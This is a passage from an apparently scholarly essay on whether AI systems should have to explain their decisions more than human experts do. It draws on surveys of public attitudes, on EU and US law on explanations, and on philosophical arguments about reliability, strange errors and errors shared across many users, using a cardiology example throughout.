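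The comparison makes the method look a little better than it should, because with so many cases a direct check of the correlation would also have found the change easily. An alarm also doesn't mean that the model is now making more errors. In this test the outcome depended on the two features in the same way in both batches, so a model that had learned the relationship well could have remained accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge theorems showing that no method can always predict when a model will get worse, and they offer their method as a source of hints.

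The detector evaluates a batch as a whole, so it would not help with one man on a new drug. If many patients took the drug and it slowed their hearts, EchoNext-Mini's attributions for heart rate might shift enough to trigger an alarm. But if the drug left every recorded input looking like a healthy patient's, the attributions would look healthy too, because the tool computes them from those inputs. A hospital could similarly check whether the reasons in its doctors' notes have changed over the past month. That check would also miss such a drug, because the cardiologist would go on writing that the trace was normal.

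### Comparison with a track record

A track record can support a definite numerical claim without any explanation. Suppose a decider has an error rate of p, and errors on different cases are independent. The chance of no errors in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, and for large n the answer is close to

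p = 3/n.

It takes many cases without an error to show that an error rate is low. After 1,000 such cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The largest group of treated children in the review of tooth staining had 58 members, so even if none had stained teeth, the true rate could have been as high as 5 per cent.

Some philosophers think a good enough record makes explanation unnecessary. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes the system's past successes and failures, formal testing, checks that small changes don't upset its results, and the judgement of experts in the field. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that trust doesn't require full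 transparency but asks for more than reliability. For scientific uses, Peters also wants explanations that are plausible and sufficiently faithful.

In Peters's example, a neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to protein deposits called plaques, and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her past readings have been highly accurate. Of these reasons, only the plaques are evidence about this patient in particular. Some recent Alzheimer's drugs remove plaques from the brain. If she had learned to read scans before those drugs existed, a plaque-free scan from a patient who took one would be weaker evidence against the disease than her record suggests.

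The 3/n calculation covers only cases of the kind that make up the record. If 10 of the 1,000 patients were taking the new drug, a perfect record leaves an error rate of up to 26 per cent plausible for patients on it. If none were taking it, the record sets no limit on their error rate. Durán and Jongsma's argument is sound for ordinary patients, but before it can apply to the man on the drug, somebody has to show that the process is reliable for people like him.

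One response is to count kinds of case instead of patients. Suppose a cardiologist has dealt with 30 unfamiliar drugs that made ECGs misleading, and caught the problem every time. The calculation then puts her failure rate on such drugs below about 10 per cent, provided the next drug resembles a random draw from the same range. Few cardiologists will have encountered that many. Developers can run a similar test on an AI model by removing one group of patients from the training data, retraining the model, testing it on that group, and repeating this for other groups. Each round tests a slightly different model, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about the version in use.

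Any such count depends on deciding which cases are of the same kind, and nobody can decide that from the record alone. Howick and colleagues point out that even people who simply extend past results to new patients have to judge that the two groups are similar, and that the grounds for this judgement must come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of mechanisms. Suppose two men take different drugs, both released last month and neither in the record of 1,000 patients. One drug coats the stomach and never enters the blood, and the other changes the heart's electrical signal. A cardiologist who understands what produces an ECG has good reason to apply the record to the first man and to send the second for a scan.

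## Is more explanation demanded of AI than of human experts?

The cardiologist who sends the second man for a scan may never have to explain how she reads an ECG. If an AI model gave him the same advice, he might well ask how it reached that conclusion. Demanding more explanation from AI systems than from people who make the same decisions would be a double standard. Researchers can test for this by describing the same decision to two groups and changing only whether a person or an AI system makes it.

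*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) compared how much explanation people demand of humans and algorithms for three kinds of decision, with about 200 online respondents for each. In one, a judge or an algorithm rated a man who had stolen a car as likely to reoffend, and he got five years in prison as a result. In the others, a recruiter or an algorithm screened recorded job interviews, and a radiologist or an algorithm made diagnoses from scans. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as one that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly how it had weighted the information. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* gives the average demand for explanation.

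| Decision | Demanded of a person | Demanded of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Job interviews | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Medical scans | 5.43 | 5.77 |

Respondents demanded more explanation from the algorithm in all three cases, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But they also demanded a lot of explanation from people. Every score was above the midpoint of 4, and the gap for medical scans was only a third of a point. The wording may have widened the gaps a little, because it is more natural to ask exactly how a program weights its information than to ask the same of a judge. Some respondents may also have assumed that judges give reasons anyway.

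A missing explanation also seems to hurt an AI system's reputation more than a person's. *Rejected by an AI?* compared how fair people thought a job rejection was when it came from an AI or a human, with or without an explanation. An explanation raised the average fairness rating of the process from 2.12 to 2.32 for the human and from 1.70 to 2.10 for the AI, so the process was rated about as fair with an AI that gave an explanation as with a human who gave none.

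### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand less explanation from a judge than from an algorithm because they believe they already know how judges decide. On this account, someone who wonders how a judge assesses a defendant imagines making the assessment herself and assumes that the judge does much the same. Psychologists call this projection. People find it harder to project onto an algorithm because they think of algorithms as unlike themselves.

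If people only imagine that they understand a judge, they should feel they understand less after trying to explain what the judge does, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did after trying to explain zips. Bonezzi and colleagues asked about 400 people per decision to rate their understanding from 1 to 7. Half did so straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process in detail.

| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
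|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered respondents' ratings of their own understanding of both human and algorithmic decision-makers, but far more for humans. Afterwards, respondents thought they understood judges hardly better than algorithms, though they still thought they understood recruiters somewhat better.

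Two further experiments, with 400 people each, tested whether projection causes the illusion. In the first, the researchers told some respondents that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. This changed how well respondents thought they understood their own way of judging. If respondents project, it should also change how well they think they understand a judge, and it did. After trying to explain the judge's process, respondents who had heard that the task was easy lowered their ratings of how well they understood it by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who had heard that it was difficult. For an algorithm, the falls were 0.72 and 0.91, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents' ratings of how well they understood themselves also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76)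 than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

In the other experiment, some respondents first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. The exercise reduced the illusion of understanding the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36 but had no clear effect on the illusion of understanding the algorithm.

This is good evidence that projection makes people overestimate how well they understand human experts. It is weaker evidence that projection explains the double standard, because the researchers measured the demand for explanation in one set of experiments and the illusion in another. Nobody tested whether people who lose the illusion start to demand more explanation from judges. Bonezzi and colleagues also accept that projection is probably not the only cause, and that it could instead make people trust humans less. A person who knows she would be tempted to favour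 applicants like herself may suspect a recruiter of the same bias and trust an algorithm more.

*Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022), a commentary for the British Psychological Society, offers a simpler explanation. Becoming a judge takes years of competition, so people may take a judge's career as evidence of sound judgement and feel less need to hear the reasoning. Young adds that a solid record of good decisions would do the same for an algorithm. The experiments cannot rule this out, because the descriptions did not include how often either decider was right. If Young is correct, people apply the same standard to humans and algorithms, and ask for an explanation when they lack other evidence of competence.

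### When accuracy and explanation conflict

People might want explanations from AI and still give them up for more accurate answers. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of preferences for explanation and accuracy, with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When asked only how important it was that an AI's decisions could be explained, respondents rated it well above "moderately important", with the highest ratings for parole decisions. The ratings were much the same whether the AI was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. They were higher when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as a limited supply of vaccines.

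The researchers then made respondents trade accuracy against explainability, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". On average, respondents favoured accuracy, and did so more strongly when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which they had valued explanation most. The preference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, which is surprising because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless.

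A British survey seems to find the opposite. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 62 per cent of 3,513 UK residents thought an explanation should always accompany an automated decision, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more. The 62 per cent appears to include the 37 per cent who thought humans should always make such decisions and be able to explain them. Nussberger's respondents could not choose a human decision-maker, since both ends of the slider were AI systems. The British option also presupposes that a human who makes the decision can explain it, which Bonezzi's respondents believed too until they tried to describe how.

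How much explanation people want from AI also depends on what is being decided. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* reports on citizens' juries, in which members of the public discussed the choice between the two at length. They were less willing to give up accuracy for explanation in healthcare than in other areas. Those who favoured explanation said that it makes biases easier to find and helps people learn and improve their prospects. A rejected job applicant can act on an explanation in a way that a stroke patient usually can't.

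Some people may want a particular kind of reasoning as well as an explanation. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between equally accurate AI systems. One could not explain how it reached its answers, one accurately reported reasoning that felt foreign, and one accurately reported reasoning like that of a thoughtful, informed person. Clear majorities preferred the last in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, military targeting and the allocation of medical resources. People were least likely to mind which system they got for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings. The survey had no human decider for comparison, so it does not show whether people want more of this from AI than from each other.

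The same is true of the best-known early survey of doctors. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, had 146 physicians rate the features a computer adviser should have, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). This appears to be the survey that MYCIN's builders later described as covering 200 physicians. The physicians rated the ability to explain advice highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45. They were rejecting perfection as a requirement, since no colleague meets it, rather than preferring explanation to accuracy. More than half had signed up for a course on medical computing, but their demands did not differ from those of the other physicians.

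All these surveys described accuracy as either a single level or an unspecified amount. None tested what people would choose if the accuracy had been measured on familiar cases and their own case was novel.

### European law

European law gives people a right to explanation that applies only to automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision about her if it was made solely by automated means and has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2024, Abgrall and colleagues reported considerable debate about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but a February 2025 ruling in case C-203/22 largely settled that it does.

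An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's ruling that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used. If the firm thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

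The court added that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such a counterfactual explanation could help her show that the firm had her income wrong. However, Günther and colleagues proved that this kind of explanation need not reveal anything about how the system treats other people.

This right would not have applied if an employee had read her file and refused her, although she could still have asked for a copy of her data. A company can't avoid the rule just by having a person sign off on the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it.

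Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. It applies to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask the organisation responsible for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If two recruiters reject the same applicant, one after looking at an AI ranking and the other after reading only her CV, only the first owes her an explanation under Article 86. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU discrimination law gives a rejected applicant no right to learn how an employer chose, although a refusal to tell her anything may count as evidence of discrimination.

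The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is not one of the postponed duties, so its original date appears to stand. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

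Neither right would help the man on the new drug much. A cardiologist makes the final decision, so it is not fully automated, and most diagnostic software falls under the Act's rules for products, not the list in Article 86. Those rules require the software to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, but as Abgrall and colleagues point out, they do not set a level of explainability. The hospital gets documentation, but the Act gives the patient no right to an explanation of the model's output.

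### American law

US law requires the same explanation for a credit refusal whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific main reasons. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors that the loan officer actually considered or that the scoring system actually scored. The lender must name a main factor even if its relevance to credit is unclear, but doesn't have to explain why it counts.

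The law thus requires an explanation to be faithful, but not necessarily sound. The duty is the same for a loan officer and a model, but it is easier to enforce when a model makes the decision. A loan officer may be sincerely wrong about what swayed her, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, and nobody can rerun her decision with one detail changed. An investigator can rerun a model's decision this way, though Li's credit example shows that the main reasons listed for it may still depend on which of several accurate models the lender happened to train.

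In hiring, Illinois requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it uses to evaluate them. A recruiter who watches the same videos doesn't have to give applicants a similar explanation.

In the federal courts, human experts face a stricter rule than AI systems for now. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify only if the side calling her shows that her opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under the official notes to the rule, an expert who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to her conclusion. The judge is not supposed to take her word for it, and the other side can cross-examine her.

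A machine's output can reach a court without an expert to vouch for it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The committee responsible published the proposal in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. On the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

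Under a 2016 US law, some programs that advise clinicians are exempt from regulation as medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A program that analyses an ECG signal can't use the exemption, however well its output is explained. It has to go through the FDA's device review, which an opaque model can pass if its test results are good enough. A cardiologist who advises a colleague needs a licence, which she gets through training and examinations. She doesn't need to show that the colleague can follow her reasoning.

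### What human experts already owe

Bonezzi and colleagues write that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they make decisions. This is roughly right about recruiters but too strong about judges and physicians.

A federal judge in the US must state the reasons for a sentence in open court, and the European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of a fair trial. The reasons can be brief, and juries usually give none. An appeal court examines whether the stated reasons support the decision, not whether they were what actually moved the judge. American lenders, by contrast, must give the actual reasons for their decisions.

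In one of the best-known disputes about an opaque algorithm, the court demanded more explanation from judges than from the algorithm's maker. Eric Loomis, whose case Bonezzi and colleagues use to introduce the subject, got six years in prison after a court considered his COMPAS risk score. He objected that he could not know how the score was calculated because the formula was secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, so the company did not have to reveal the formula. But the court required judges who use such scores to give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own.

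Doctors owe explanations when they ask for consent to treatment. The leading British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), concerned a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not told her of a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of risks that would matter to them, and of reasonable alternatives. Depending on the state, American doctors must disclose either what a reasonable patient would want to know or what doctors normally disclose.

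These duties are about what a treatment may do to the patient. A cardiologist who recommends surgery has to explain its risks, but she doesn't have to say which part of the trace convinced her that the patient needs it. She owes him the same information if an AI model suggested the operation.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it bind people who decide without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | An account that lets the person understand and challenge an automated decision | No |
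| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Video interview law (Illinois) | Advance notice of how the AI works and what it evaluates | No |
| Credit refusals (US) | The specific reasons that actually counted | Yes, equally |
| Evidence Rule 702 (US) | Reliable methods, reliably applied | Yes, and it does not yet cover machine output offered without an expert |
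| FDA exemption (US) | Advice whose basis a clinician can review, or else device regulation | No, they need a licence instead |
| Reasons for sentences (US federal courts) | Stated reasons for the sentence | Yes |
| Consent to treatment (UK and US) | Risks and alternatives | Yes, wherever the advice came from |

The law requires more explanation of AI than of people in European decisions about hiring and credit, and in Illinois job interviews. It requires the same of both for American credit refusals, and would require roughly the same for expert evidence if Rule 707 were adopted. In medicine the comparison mostly doesn't work, because regulators require test results for software and qualifications for doctors, and the explanation patients receive is about the treatment.

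Most of these rules concern a decision already made, and a lender or recruiter can satisfy them without considering whether the applicant was unlike anyone in its records. The evidence rules come closest to addressing novel cases. Rule 702 requires experts to apply their methods reliably to the facts of the case, and the draft note to Rule 707 would have judges consider whether a model's training data represent the people involved and whether anyone has validated the model in sufficiently similar circumstances. A lawyer for the man on the new drug could challenge EchoNext-Mini on both points and cross-examine the cardiologist on much the same ones.

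## Is the stricter demand on AI justified?

Some philosophers think it is inconsistent to demand more explanation from AI than from human experts. Others reply that AI fails in ways people don't, so it needs closer scrutiny. But the need for closer scrutiny does not by itself justify requiring explanations. A hospital could instead test a model more, monitor its results more carefully, or limit what it may decide.

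### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suggest that people set an unrealistically high standard for AI because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as the people who make such decisions.
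2. If that is so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent.

The first premise rests on evidence that people's stated reasons often don't match what led to their decisions. The second rests on the fact that we let people make decisions anyway. If we accept this limited transparency from a cardiologist, we should also accept it from a model.

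Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations from AI, but of the kind people usually give. These explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. For example, a cardiologist might explain that she ordered a scan because she suspected valve disease, and nobody would ask her to describe her neurons. On this view, an explanation of a model's output doesn't have to describe the model's weights either.

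Nobody has established the first premise. Researchers have tested human and AI explanations on different tasks, and Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, knew of no study comparing how well the two predict later decisions.

The philosopher Alex John London made a medical version of the argument in 2019, comparing AI with treatments as well as with doctors. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) note his examples of aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. The doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked, and London thinks they should judge AI the same way. He warns that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed.

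The comparison with drugs is weakest for new cases. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quote the objection that drug trial results apply to patients elsewhere, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model had outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that hospitals need to know how developers trained and tested a model, not why it gave each output. This seems right for the lighting problem. A trial run with the hospital's own images would have revealed it, while an explanation of a correct diagnosis elsewhere would not have. Drug trial results don't always apply to new patients either, as the deaths of elderly patients on benoxaprofen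 showed.

### How ethicists divide

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, found 44 papers that took a position on whether medical AI must be explainable. Seventeen said it must, and three of those accepted only models simple enough to understand directly. The other 27 rejected a general requirement, but 10 of them said the need for explanation depends on context, such as how much is at stake or whether there is any alternative.

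Many of the remaining 17 papers call for clinical testing and for information about a model's data, biases and risks, and none proposes leaving opaque models unsupervised. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what kind of scrutiny to require. The count can't show which side is right, and it omits papers that discuss explanation without taking a position.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They find the case against opaque systems that act alone compelling. But they complain that many arguments for explanation assume the model decides alone, when a doctor usually makes the decision and can explain it herself. They also point out that doctors treat "idiopathic" illnesses, which have no known cause, and patients can still give informed consent. The comparison is fair as far as consent goes, but a doctor who calls an illness idiopathic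 is telling the patient that nobody knows the cause, and a model's output may come with no such warning.

They argue mathematically that the best explainable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true, but the two could be equally accurate. Rudin's short list of rules, for example, did about as well as COMPAS. Also, the most accurate model on past cases may not be the best one for patients on a new drug.

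### Equal opacity, unequal risk

Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, the hidden processes may be more dangerous in one than in the other. Hill describes human opacity as stable, uniform and safe, because our unconscious processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill cites writers who fear that an AI system could follow its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no person would choose to do. Hill also argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may produce new forms that are harder to detect.

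Human decisions are hardly safe, as conceded in the second example, but Hill's argument requires only that they be safer than AI decisions. Stability is harder to judge. An ECG model with fixed weights doesn't get tired, so in one respect it is more stable than a cardiologist. The instability in AI comes from developers replacing one version with another.

Hill concludes that we should hold AI to a higher standard of transparency. The argument supports stricter precautions, but more explanations of the usual kind may be the wrong precaution because, as Hill says, plausible, human-sounding reasons could disguise what is dangerous in an AI system's actual process. Testing every new version would be more useful, as would studying the model's workings closely enough to find the danger. Hill also accepts that the difference between AI and people might disappear if AI changed as slowly as people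 do and we had observed it for a long time. The stricter standard could then end even if no one had explained how AI works.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a stricter standard for particular situations, with automated transport among their concerns. They argue that when a technical fault makes a machine malfunction, we need an explanation of its design, because one that mentions only beliefs and goals won't identify the fault. Suppose a software update makes an ECG model read every heart rate as half its true value. An explanation that the model took the patient's heart to be slow would be accurate, but the hospital needs to know that the update caused the error.

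This is a good reason to demand technical explanations, though perhaps not a double standard. If a cardiologist began to misread traces after a small stroke, her colleagues would also need to know about the stroke, whatever reasons she gave for her readings. The duty would fall mainly on the manufacturer, which could meet it by keeping records of software changes and letting investigators see the code, without attaching an explanation to every ECG.

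Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. That may explain why we can inspect a model more intrusively than a person, but not why we need to.

### Errors nobody would expect

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. A tired driver might miss a real traffic light but would be unlikely to brake for the moon. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, discuss such "strange errors" in medicine. They argue that these errors cut AI output off from human understanding and leave a doctor who uses an opaque model in a situation she can't rationally resolve. She can ask a colleague who disagrees with her diagnosis to explain why, and then look for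 the mistake. But when the model's output conflicts with her diagnosis, it may reflect something she missed or an error that no colleague would make.

The philosophical paper *Trustworthy AI* concludes that reliability carries less weight in a model than in a human expert. It argues that strange errors will lead to some harms whose risks nobody could have anticipated and for which nobody will be to blame.

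The pattern of errors matters even when an expert and an AI system have the same track record. Suppose a cardiologist and a model each misread 50 out of 1,000 ECGs, and 100 of the traces are blurred. If 40 of the cardiologist's errors are on blurred traces, a perfect second reader who checks only the blurred traces will catch those 40. If the model's errors are spread evenly, the same amount of checking will catch only 5.

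Some evidence suggests that people misjudge where language models will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of people judging how a model would do on one question after seeing how it did on another. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but "Potemkin understanding" is another reason for caution, because a model's good explanation can lead people to trust it with a question it will get wrong.

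Strange errors can also be useful when a model gives a second opinion. Suppose a cardiologist and a model each miss 5 per cent of sick patients. If their errors are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of sick patients will be missed by both. If the model makes exactly the same mistakes as the cardiologist, it will catch none of the patients the cardiologist missed. When the two disagree, the hospital can often settle the matter with a better test, such as an ultrasound scan.

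Strange errors are therefore a good reason to test models on odd cases and have people check them, but they justify demanding explanations only if the explanations reveal the errors. A display that highlighted the moon would have shown the driver what was wrong, but the driver could also have seen this by looking out of the window.

### Errors that everyone makes at once

A single model may advise thousands of doctors, so they could all make the same mistake at once, and the model's error rate doesn't measure that risk. Suppose a new disease appears, and each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1 per cent chance of a blind spot for it. About 10 doctors will miss the disease, and the chance that more than 20 will is below 0.2 per cent. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely entirely on one model, which has the same 1 per cent chance of a blind spot. There is a 1 per cent chance that they will all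 miss the disease, and otherwise none will. The expected number of doctors who miss it is 10 in both cases, but only the shared model creates a serious risk of mass failure.

A shared blind spot also makes second opinions less useful. The chance that two doctors both have the blind spot is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 100 if they both rely on the model. Independent doctors are also more likely to discover the blind spot, because 990 of them can recognise the disease and may notice that the others can't, whereas no doctor who relies on the model will disagree when it misses the disease.

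Real doctors are not fully independent, because they read the same textbooks. Let n be the number of doctors, p each doctor's chance of a blind spot, and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two doctors' blind spots. The variance of the number who miss the disease is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of doctors who err typically falls from the average of 10. With 1,000 doctors who each have a 1 per cent chance of error, it is about 3 if the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, about 32 if ρ is 0.1, and nearly 100 if ρ is 1. Even a small correlation makes it much more likely that many doctors will err at once. Cardiologists' errors about the new drug may be highly correlated, since all of them learned to trust a normal trace.

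Hill counts uniformity in people's favour, whereas here it is the source of the danger, but the two points are compatible. People are similar enough to predict one another but usually different enough not to share every mistake. AI models can differ too much from one another for people to know what to expect, while copies of any one model all make the same mistakes.

Most remedies for shared errors don't involve explanation. Hospitals could use models trained on different data, try a new model at a few sites first, or scan a random sample of the patients it clears. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct every copy at once.

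Explanations can help if they reveal the shared fault. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) imagines a hospital using a much-discussed model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often, but only because they had received intensive care. If the hospital used the model to choose whom to send home, it would send away people who needed that care.

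Many doctors would object if they read that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. If each of 1,000 doctors independently had only a 0.5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting the fault, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. This is a good argument for publishing explanations of widely used models. London replies that the model may have been right about the risk under standard care, and that fuller data on treatment would have shown how dangerous asthma is without treatment. But somebody first had to realise that the data were incomplete, and an explanation can prompt that. An explanation won't help with the new drug if none of the doctors knows what the drug does to an ECG.

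### Reasons that people live up to

People often act on a reason after giving it, even if it didn't influence them before. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of relevant experience. If she hires someone with less experience the next day, her colleagues may call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to follow her stated reason. Peters challenges the first premise by arguing that this process, which philosophers call "mindshaping", makes human explanations more informative about later decisions.

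Some evidence comes from follow-ups to the experiments on faces. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another experiment, researchers misled people about which side of a political question they had taken. Many people's views shifted, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

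LIME and SHAP can't have this effect, because they don't influence the model they explain. If a LIME explanation attributes a model's output to age when the model relied on ethnicity, the model will go on relying on ethnicity. A language model that writes its reasons first is an intermediate case, since the reasons may affect the answer. But they won't normally affect its answer to a different user, whereas a cardiologist can remember what she told her last patient.

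Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions. The evidence supports that claim better than it supports Peters's suggestion that people usually follow the reasons they give. Peters bases this suggestion partly on how rarely people accuse one another of inconsistency. But a patient who sees only one decision can't tell whether the next patient got a different one, and the bushfire commanders contradicted themselves about identical fires.

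In a novel case, keeping to a stated reason can also cause the error. Suppose the cardiologist tells the first man that his normal trace shows a healthy heart. If she is consistent, she will tell the man on the new drug the same thing. Her explanation helps us predict that verdict, but the verdict is wrong.

Peters's argument gives hospitals a reason to warn patients that an explanation tool doesn't commit the model to anything. It also gives developers a reason to test whether a model applies its stated reasons consistently, since no colleague will object if it doesn't.

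Adams argues that we can often explain an expert's judgement even when she can't, by looking at her training and the norms of her profession. A cardiologist who can't say why she distrusts a trace may have learned to distrust traces like it from a teacher who could explain why. Adams thinks an explanation that others find can be as good as one the expert gives, but doubts we can explain AI this way, because a model's learning is not reliably tied to norms that people have examined and accepted.

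Despite that difference, records of a model's training can explain some of its failures. For the man on the new drug, the most useful fact about either the expert or the AI system is that the training included nobody who took the drug. Adams's argument therefore also supports requiring developers to disclose what they trained their models on.

### Fairness to people who are refused

Explanation may matter even when it prevents no errors. Rueda and colleagues consider how to allocate scarce donated livers. An accurate model could help direct the livers to the patients who would benefit most, but fairness also depends on how the hospital decides. Rueda and colleagues argue that if the model is opaque, a patient who is refused a liver can't check the decision for bias or hold anyone accountable for it.

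This is a strong reason to explain such decisions, but it applies equally to people. A transplant committee that refused to give reasons would be unfair in the same way. The argument also has little bearing on novel cases. Even if a hospital honestly explained why one patient is lower on the list, the model could still misjudge the next patient because he has an unfamiliar liver disease.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness and the ability to challenge decisions depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. On this view, it matters more that an explanation is sound than that it is faithful to the algorithm. That seems right for the patient, who wants to know whether she should have received the liver. But the hospital also has to decide whether to keep using the model, and a sound reason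 is not enough for that if it played no part in producing the decision.

### Judging by results

Opponents of an explanation requirement usually say that results matter most. Buijsman replies that results often favour explanation too, because people who use an accurate model don't necessarily make accurate decisions. In one experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people without AI were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Those advised by a model that was 86 per cent accurate were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements.

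People can also rely on a model too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those who used a model that was 85 per cent accurate made worse choices than those whose model was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot started making more mistakes, people who had seen only its answers relied on it as much as before. Explanations seemed to reduce this overreliance, which is the most direct evidence here that they can help when conditions change.

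The first two studies show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have brought little or no improvement, and suggests that this is because they don't make models understandable. Better explanations might work, but hospitals can't use them yet because nobody has developed them.

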